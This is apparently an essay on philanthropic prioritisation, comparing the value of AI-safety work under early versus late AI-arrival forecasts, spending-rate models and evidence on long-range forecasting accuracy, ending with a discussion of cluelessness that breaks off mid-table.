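Here *p* is the chance that AI arrives in that period, *n* is how useful today's work will turn out to be, allowing for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive if AI arrives then. The ratio for *r* is inverted because value is proportional to 1/*x*. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where he and Ord then worked. Eight estimates covered the first ratio and five covered each of the others. The table includes a fourth ratio, *h*, from his second model.

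| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of arrival, *p*(S)/*p*(L) | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Usefulness of today's work, *n*(S)/*n*(L) | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the deadline, *r*(L)/*r*(S) | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, *h*(L)/*h*(S) | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. Although these researchers thought AI was between four and five times as likely to arrive later as to arrive soon, the extra unit did about three times as much good when aimed at the case where AI arrives soon.

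The second model assumes that the work on each problem grows exponentially, and that anyone who enlarges the total by 1% today keeps it 1% larger forever. The logarithm of *x* then rises by log 1.01 whatever *x* turns out to be, so the deadline stops mattering. What matters is how large a percentage one more unit adds now, which is 1/*h*, where *h* is the work people have done so far:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S) = 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66

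Work on a later arrival is now worth about 50% more than work on an early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the two models. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also weakly favoured more work on early arrival than people were then doing.

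The estimates don't support much more than that. With the most extreme guesses for every ratio, the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153, and the second's from 0.17 to 17. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. With the other medians fixed, the first model favours early arrival as long as the later problem will receive more than about three times as much work, which four of the five researchers thought it would. If we keep 0.22 for the chance of arrival and try all 25 pairings of the other estimates, 19 favour early arrival. The second model's conclusion reverses if the later problem has received more than about 4.5 times as much work so far, and two of the five researchers put the ratio above that.

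The logarithm matters as much as any of the inputs, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Suppose the chance of success rose instead with the square root of total work, so that returns diminished more slowly. The factor of 10 in the first model would shrink to about 3.2, and the answer would be 1.04, almost exactly even.

Estimates of *r* can also mislead, because the expected value of extra work depends on the average of 1/*r*. If a problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, the average is 550. But futures in which few people work on the problem count for more than people expect, so one more researcher-year is worth as much, on average, as it would be if the total were certain to be 182.

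### The same ratio with a 2026 forecast

The estimate of 0.22 is more than ten years old. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, from a survey in April and May. Respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined as a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times what the human would cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

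Turning this into Cotton-Barratt's first ratio takes several assumptions:

- "Soon" now means up to 2046, and "later" means from 2046 to 2096.
- The panel's AGI is the same event as his "roughly human-level" AI.
- The panel's median answers describe a single set of beliefs, and the chance is evenly spread between the dates they give, with the last quarter falling between 2065 and 2100.
- His other ratios haven't changed since 2015.

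If AGI comes before 2100, the chance that it comes soon is then about 41%, and the chance that it comes later is about 56%. (The 80% cancels out.) The ratio of these chances rises from 0.22 to 0.73. The first model now gives about 11 and the second gives 2.2, so both favour preparing for early arrival.

The last assumption is the doubtful one. In 2015 the researchers believed that more work had gone into the later problem. Since then, much AI safety research has used companies' existing language models, and this work is probably more relevant to early arrival. If the two problems have now received equal amounts of work, the second model gives 0.73, which again favours work on the later problem. The first model still slightly favours work on early arrival, at 0.73 × 1.5 ≈ 1.1, even if both problems end up with the same total work.

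The wording of a forecasting question can also change the first ratio. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on an AI Impacts survey in which 1,580 AI researchers gave usable answers in December 2024. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave an even chance by 2098. The first answer makes AI more likely to arrive soon than later, while the second means it probably won't have arrived even by the end of the later period. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions probably explain part of it.

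Some forecasters have also changed their minds several times this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts of the past 18 months were too slow. Anyone who agrees with these forecasters will have little use for Cotton-Barratt's twenty-year cut-off, which he considered somewhat arbitrary, but his formula works just as well for comparing 2027 with 2035.

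### If AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes roughly that comparison. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Readers have to supply their own estimate of how likely each scenario is.

Its main addition to Cotton-Barratt's argument is that preventing a disaster is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. For work against an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from people, it multiplies two numbers:

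value of the work = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Two researchers, called Mia and Will in the note, estimated the second number by breaking it into four probabilities. Each is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the conditions in the rows above it being met.

| Chance of | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
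| Avoiding rule by a tiny group | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Putting people with good enough values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection and bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

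Mia is roughly four times as hopeful as Will, mostly because they disagree about what counts as good enough values. But only the ratios between scenarios matter here, and on those they are closer. They value the future about 30–50% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than if this happens in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it happens in 2045. (Mia's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would bring the top of that last range down to about 75%.)

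They mark down the 2027 and 2045 scenarios for different reasons. If the change comes in 2027, they expect it to be sudden, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If it comes in 2045, they think China is more likely to be in the lead, and they expect power to be more concentrated under its government. Their lower estimate for 2045 therefore depends heavily on a political forecast twenty years ahead. They say they might have ranked the 2027 scenario highest if they had made their estimates on another day, and they put more weight on the idea of including the value of the future than on their numbers.

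Taken at face value, the numbers imply that someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if she could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject can probably achieve this larger reduction, partly because so few others would have time to help. It is less convinced that funders can, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times larger in 2035 than in 2027, and it might also be able to pay AI systems to do the research.

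By contrast, work to improve a future in which people have avoided a takeover is useful only if they do avoid one. Forethought thinks people are more likely to avoid a takeover if they have more time to prepare, so it tentatively recommends that those doing this work plan for later dates, such as 2045.

The thresholds change once likelihood is included. If someone thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she needs to lower the risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one to justify preparing for 2027. If she agrees with Lifland and colleagues that 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, about half as much is enough. The forecast therefore matters at least as much as anything in the table. She would also have very little time to prepare for 2027, since that scenario ends in thirteen months and most new research projects would barely have hired anyone by then.

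### Projects that take years to pay off

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad enough and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. In 2014 he had relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The definitions differ, but the date has hardly changed and the time left has fallen by half. In 2014 he recommended about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more direct research. That decade has passed, so by his original reasoning such research should be much less premature now.

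But he thinks the median is the least useful part of his forecast. He puts only an 80% chance on transformative AI arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks everyone should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed people still disagree so much and many of them are unsure themselves. Before his November update, Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting transformative AI soon, had a forecast that implied a 28% chance of its arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely of those terms would mean ignoring almost two thirds of the probability.

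Ord illustrates how to plan under this uncertainty with the example of a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He sees only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He used to think it was too late to write another one. In an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value in this way and still be the best choice, if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

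If *c* is the chance that AI arrives first, a slow project beats a quick one when it would do more than 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) times as much good. With Ord's 20%, the slow project has to do more than 1.25 times as much good, and with 80%, more than five times as much. A slow project that would do ten times as much good is the better choice until the chance reaches 90%. So two people with very different forecasts can sometimes agree about whether to write the book.

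Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be in five years, which by Cotton-Barratt's argument makes direct work more valuable today. In some cases this matters more than the risk of being too late. If the same work is worth three times as much now as it will be in five years, the book has to be 3.75 times as good as the quick project, even on Ord's own forecast. For someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for these effects.

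Some of the evidence comes from his own career. He co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined it. He also says that ten years ago a colleague had to explain the idea of AI governance to him, and that the field now has hundreds of people. But he chose projects that worked, and most new organisations and fields don't grow like that.

Preparing for AI to arrive early and starting a long project can both look foolish afterwards. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid preparing for an early arrival, because someone who spends twenty years on an unlikely danger will usually seem to have wasted them. Ord now worries that people avoid long projects because they imagine how they would feel if AI made years of work useless. He says in the interview that feeling like a "chump" doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

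He thinks governments are doing too little to prepare for early arrival. The people who already work on AI risk may be doing too much, though he isn't sure. He would prefer people to specialise. Those who can achieve something this year should do it, those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, and somebody should be preparing for each plausible date. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under half. He is stricter about individual plans, rejecting any that need more time than that or would fail if the crucial events came later.

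### How fast to spend the money

A foundation can spread its spending over many years, so it needs a rate as well as a date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated one for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year she spends some on research and some on influence over the companies and governments that develop AI, and the rest earns a return:

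yearly change in money = return on savings − spending on research − spending on influence

Spending has diminishing returns, and doubling the research budget in a given year produces only 1.23 times as much new research. What she has already bought also decays. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses about half in less than three years, and buying more of it gets dearer as others compete for it. Research and influence together make up her "preparedness", and the chance *Q* that AI goes well depends on how prepared she is when it arrives. The best schedule is the one that maximises

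∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is how likely AI is to arrive at time *t* and *d* is a discount rate of 2% a year. The discount has nothing to do with caring less about later people. It allows for the chance that some other disaster, or some other change, will make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer found these rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the money she has. (A range means that they give slightly different figures for the same case.)

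| Making AI safe is | AI likely by 2030 | by 2040 | by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The column headings are median dates. At the time, funders were spending at most 3% a year, which was too slow in every case. The rates are highest when time is short, as one would expect. The last row is less obvious and depends on the shape of *Q*, which is an S-curve here, whereas Cotton-Barratt used a logarithm. The first unit of work is worth the most on a logarithmic curve, but on an S-curve early units achieve little, the middle ones achieve a lot, and returns diminish only after that. One unit of preparedness adds about five times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 5%. So when the problem is hard, a funder with time does better to save until she can afford to reach the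 steep part of the curve, but if AI is close, she has to spend quickly to get there.

This tests Hanson's idea of waiting more fairly than argument alone could. In one version, the funder gets a reliable warning six months before AI arrives and can spend a tenth of her money in that time. This raises her overall score by 36%. But it also raises the best rate of spending before the warning, so expecting plenty of notice isn't necessarily a reason to save.

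The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes and sometimes no longer. One of them, the assumption that the money was growing by 20% a year, went out of date almost at once. It was based on an estimate that effective altruism's donors had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the model came out. Without him, the growth since 2015 would have been around 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer had tried a rate of 5% as a "highly pessimistic" case. The best rate of spending was then lower, but still higher than what funders were doing, so within the model it remains true that they were spending too slowly. Another test suggested that having the money mattered more than timing its spending perfectly. Halving the funder's starting money cut her score by about 31%, whereas the best schedule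 usually beat simply spending each year's returns by only 5–15%.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder does nearly all the research that counts, and there is no good way to include what universities and companies would do without her. Cook and Corlouer consider this the model's biggest weakness, and it is the problem Cotton-Barratt's *x* was meant to deal with. The funder can ignore universities and companies if they would do very little, but if they would do a great deal, her schedule hardly matters, and a donor in that position might do more good by buying nets.

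## How well long-run effects can be forecast

The models of timing above depend on forecasts of events, such as the year in which AI can replace a company's research staff, and forecasts of effects, such as how far another $10 million of safety research would lower the risk. The economist David Rhys Bernard calls these "state" and "impact" forecasts in Manifund's *Superforecaster predictions of long-term impacts*, an application for money to study impact forecasts.

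A donor choosing between present and future problems needs to forecast the effects of work on each. This is harder than forecasting events, because she has to estimate the difference between what would happen with the work and what would happen without it. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and she can estimate each figure to within two percentage points. Her estimate of the effect could then be anything from a five-point cut to a three-point increase. The errors cancel if both figures are off by the same amount in the same direction, but she can't easily tell whether they are.

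A forecast that mentions the action can still mislead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) imagines asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A forecaster could rightly answer yes because a bad economy would help the Democrats win, even if their winning did the economy no harm. Similarly, places with many malaria charities tend to have a lot of malaria because charities go where the disease is common.

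Most studies of accuracy test forecasts of events, so their results are probably better than a donor who forecasts effects could expect.

### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 secessions and border changes. Some of the forecasters were specialists in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. After the last 25-year period ended in 2022, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts with what had happened.

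They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives it 10% scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The "same answer for all" column in the table shows the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how many countries would change and gave every country the same probability.

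| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Same answer for all | Generalists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secessions | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was half that of the imaginary forecaster. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The border specialists did no better than the generalists, and by 25 years neither group was far ahead of the imaginary forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues think a plausible reason for this difference is that building a bomb depends on engineering, which scientists understand much better than why borders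 move.

These results come from very few people and events. At most 15 forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn that the questions were easy and the period calm. So the study shows that useful 25-year forecasts are possible on some subjects, but not how common those subjects are.

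Past forecasts give only limited evidence of how accurate long-range forecasts are. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review, Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the question rest on anecdotes. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and few came with a probability or a simple rule to compare them against. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only 4% too high. But extending the growth rate of the early 1970s would have given a figure within 10% of the truth, so it is hard to say how much skill the forecast took.

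### Forecasts of AI and other technology

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its paper *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. Some were experts in a particular risk, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

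The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters expected too little of AI and too much of green technology. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These outcomes all depended on the same rapid progress, so underestimating them is closer to one mistake than to four. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

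Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue", partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat the rule that the trend will continue.

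These scores give a donor little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between how accurate people were and how large they thought the long-term risks were. The two groups disagreed strongly about extinction but had given similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the results could hardly have shown which group was right. The next batch of questions can be scored in 2030.

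More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected machines to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had been more hopeful than most, but even he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

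AI can also progress more slowly than people predict. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario they had written with colleagues. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or national income by now, and Todd says they were right. That matters to a donor who wants to know how AI will affect people rather than how well it will do on tests.

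It is also possible to be right about causes and wrong about dates. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing power with five guesses at how much of it human-level AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her main assumptions have held up well, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. (This compares one forecast with others, since nobody knows the true date yet.)

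### Predicting what a programme will do

Researchers can score forecasts of effects against trial results, because the control group shows roughly what would have happened anyway. For *Predicting experimental results*, 208 academic experts predicted how 15 treatments would perform in an online experiment. The average of their forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, out of a maximum of 1. But 96% of the individual experts did worse than the average forecast, so a donor who consults one expert shouldn't expect that accuracy.

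The economist Eva Vivalt helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies' results. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects on the site, 66 of which have results. People expected larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was still a fairly good guide to the results. *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024) reports a test with longer horizons, in which 511 people predicted the results of seven trials that had measured effects for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people, though that is a fairly low standard.

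In a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard tried to measure how quickly such forecasts get worse as they extend further ahead. He used eight trials in poorer countries that tested programmes such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, and followed people for 5 to 20 years. A statistical model predicted each trial's later results from its earlier ones. For instance, it could use two or six years of data to predict how deworming would affect income in the tenth year. Comparing forecasts of the same result from different years let him separate the effect of forecasting further ahead from differences in how hard the results were to predict.

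He measured the programmes' effects in standard deviations and found that the average squared error grew by 0.0009 a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are about as consistent with no growth as with growth at twice the estimated rate.

Bernard then applied an adjustment like Karnofsky's, using a prior with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.054:

weight on the forecast = 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + yearly growth in squared error × years ahead)

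His preferred estimate and his worst case give these weights:

| Growth in squared error | 1 year | 10 years | 25 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0009 a year | 98% | 86% | 71% | 38% |
| 0.0058 a year | 90% | 48% | 27% | 9% |

On the preferred estimate, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168. Even this slow decline makes a large difference to the argument from numbers. If a forecaster predicts the same benefit every year, a million years of it is worth 10,000 times as much as a century of it when the forecast is taken at face value, but only about ten times as much with these weights.

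Bernard calls it a "heroic assumption" that the trend will continue in a straight line. When he tried other curves, the weight took anywhere from 68 to 13,276 years to reach 10%. He also notes that another kind of model might suit existential risk better, because people working to reduce that risk usually hope to move the world into a lasting safe state rather than to produce a separate benefit each year.

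On the other hand, even the 9% in the bottom row could be too generous for a forecast about an untested way of preventing an AI takeover. His statistical model used early results from the programme it was predicting, and nobody has those for an untested method.

Bernard and Vivalt have also written a chapter together on the prospects of forecasting the far future. *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay by a reader who has modelled the spread of solar power in rural Nigeria, describes them as stressing incomplete data and systems that don't change in proportion to their causes.

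AI may eventually help forecast long-run effects. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, Alexander reports. The institute is now studying forecasts of effects with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

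### Whether near-term estimates are any better

Present-focused work can also depend on long-run forecasts, even though the case for it assumes that people can predict what it will achieve. In GiveWell's calculations, most of the benefit of deworming comes from the extra money that treated children earn as adults, so someone who pays for deworming today is relying on a forecast that runs for decades.

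The forecast that deworming children raises their later earnings depends mainly on one trial in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed people about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. By 2017 GiveWell was dividing the trial's result by about ten because children elsewhere have fewer worms, and by another ten as a more subjective precaution. It also assumed that the gain in earnings would last for 40 years without shrinking.

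The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing cheaply, examined the same surveys and found that the gain shrank by about 12% a year, which would leave little more than a quarter of it after ten years. The institute calculated that the total benefit was 60% smaller than GiveWell thought. GiveWell agreed there was some evidence of decline but argued that the gain started from a higher level, and it expected to lower its estimate by 10–30%. Cohen, in *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, credits the institute's criticism for the change. He also looked at ten other long-run studies, but their results conflicted on whether such gains shrink or grow.

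Two groups with the same 20 years of data at first produced estimates of the total benefit of deworming that differed by a factor of 2.5. The Happier Lives Institute welcomed the revision but said the answer still depends on a judgement about one noisy study. Another analysis, *A can of worms*, found no significant long-term effect of deworming on how people felt about their lives.

Malaria nets and medicine need much shorter forecasts, because most of the deaths they prevent would have happened within a year or two. Short forecasts can still be wrong. GiveWell reviewed its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian families to have infants vaccinated, and found the programme about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had estimated. In *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), Cohen gives three reasons: central costs were spread over more children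 than expected, the charity found cheaper ways to work, and Nigeria's currency lost value, so each dollar paid for more.

GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that a 2021 grant for adding iron and vitamins to flour in India also did far better than expected. A less favorable review, of a grant of around $65 million for chlorine dispensers, led to what GiveWell called "a difficult decision". The reviews can also be wrong. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* needed corrections when staff found an error twelve days after publishing it.

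An estimate can also change without new evidence about the programme. GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better after Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) revised how it converts GiveWell's units of benefit into its own.

Errors of this size would matter to someone choosing between nets and vaccination, but much less to someone comparing nets with AI safety, where changing one assumption can multiply the result by a thousand. Near-term estimates therefore deserve more trust, though the case for trusting them is much clearer for nets than for deworming. A donor who prefers present-focused work because its effects are predictable thus has a reason to favor nets among the present-focused options.

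### From one year to a century

Skilled forecasters have a clear advantage in predicting events up to about a year ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study, led by Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A donor can reasonably use such forecasts to decide what to fund this year.

Over ten years, she can plan around things that change slowly or that scientists understand well. She can be fairly confident that some children will still need protection from malaria in 2036. She shouldn't choose a project that is useful only if AI has reached one particular stage by then. Over 25 years, the subject matters even more. She might give weight to a specialist's view of which countries will build nuclear weapons, but she would lose little by using the historical average to forecast border changes.

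No study has scored forecasts over a century, because that would require clear questions and probabilities written down in the 1920s. Tetlock asked his 1997 group how likely a nuclear attack was within 100 years. The nuclear specialists' average answer was 40% and the others' was 42%, but nobody can fully score those answers until 2097.

Even then, there will be only one result to score. The specialists have done better so far because they gave a lower chance of nuclear war in the first 25 years, 11% against 18%, and none happened. If one had, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk could have been 5% a year, in which case we were lucky. At that rate, the chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%.

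Small effects on rare events are even harder to check. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 billion of work on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe this century from 0.1% to 0.099%. A trial would need about 160 million copies of the world in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards.

Some work to improve the far future requires a much shorter forecast. Extinction is permanent, so a donor who wants to prevent it in 2040 only has to predict how her money would change the next fourteen years. But she also has to assume that humanity wouldn't soon go extinct for some other reason, a possibility that Christian Tarsney has tried to include in a model of how long such benefits last.

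## What to do about effects no one can estimate

Poor foresight counts against bed nets as well as AI research, because saving a life also has effects that last for centuries. A child who survives malaria may have children. She and her descendants will need land and water, and they may also invent things, pay taxes and change how their country is governed. A donor who buys nets because she distrusts long forecasts will still cause these long-run effects. If they are much larger than the good of saving the child, the donor can't say whether her gift does more good than harm.

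Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, meaning that someone can't say which of two actions is better, all effects considered. Under ordinary uncertainty, someone who bets on a fair coin doesn't know how it will land but knows what the bet is worth, whereas a clueless donor doesn't know how much good to expect from a donation.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with a case that is less troubling than it looks. A man stops on his way home to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child later does is partly a result of the man's decision to stop.

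The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that such effects fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the decision grows with each generation. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times, the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails will be about 80 on average, and after a million tosses it will be about 800. She concludes that the chance that helping the woman turns out for the best, over the whole of history, is close to 50%.

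But this needn't affect the man's decision. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The two stories cancel out when he compares expected values, which leaves the good of getting her safely across. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

Greaves's answer relies on a principle of indifference, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. As a general rule, this leads to contradictions. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, we could give "red" a chance of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because it might be any of ten colours. Greaves accepts that the general rule is false but thinks some narrower version must be true, since medical researchers rely on something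 like it when they interpret a trial. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives a similar defence, arguing that it would be strange to think that saving a random person is more likely to cause a genocide thousands of years from now than to prevent one.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think one action would have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think it would have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Preventing a child's death adds one person to the population, but parents may also change how many children they have when fewer die. Even if the population grows, there are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few. Emily Clough has warned that foreign money for health care could also make governments less inclined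 to provide it and citizens less inclined to demand it. None of these arguments has an equally plausible opposite that cancels it out.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is therefore worse than she believes. But the complex cases are the ones that matter to a donor, and they raise a problem whether or not the simple ones do. Greaves thinks such worries lead some people to give less, or nothing.

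### Malaria nets or wishes

The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children. In 2013 it arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day in San Francisco fighting pretend crime as Batman's helper, "Batkid", in front of thousands of people. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists repaid. An average wish costs about $7,500, and GiveWell's 2018 estimates implied that the same money spent on mosquito nets would save more than one child's life. Effective altruists often use this comparison to show that some charities do far more good than others.

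Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer funding malaria nets to granting the wishes of sick children, or the reverse. He doesn't dispute GiveWell's figures for the lives that nets save, but he argues that these direct effects matter far less than the indirect ones, for which our evidence is too poor to support a precise probability.

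Mogensen follows Greaves in representing such a donor's beliefs by a set of different probability functions, each of which fits the evidence. Under what he calls the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the set. If one of two options has the higher expected value under some functions and the other does under the rest, the donor may choose either.

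*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with invented numbers. The example has three beneficiaries: a child the nets would save, a sick child who would get a wish, and the future as a whole. The future goes well unless the world depletes its resources. Each cell gives the values for the three beneficiaries in that order.

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
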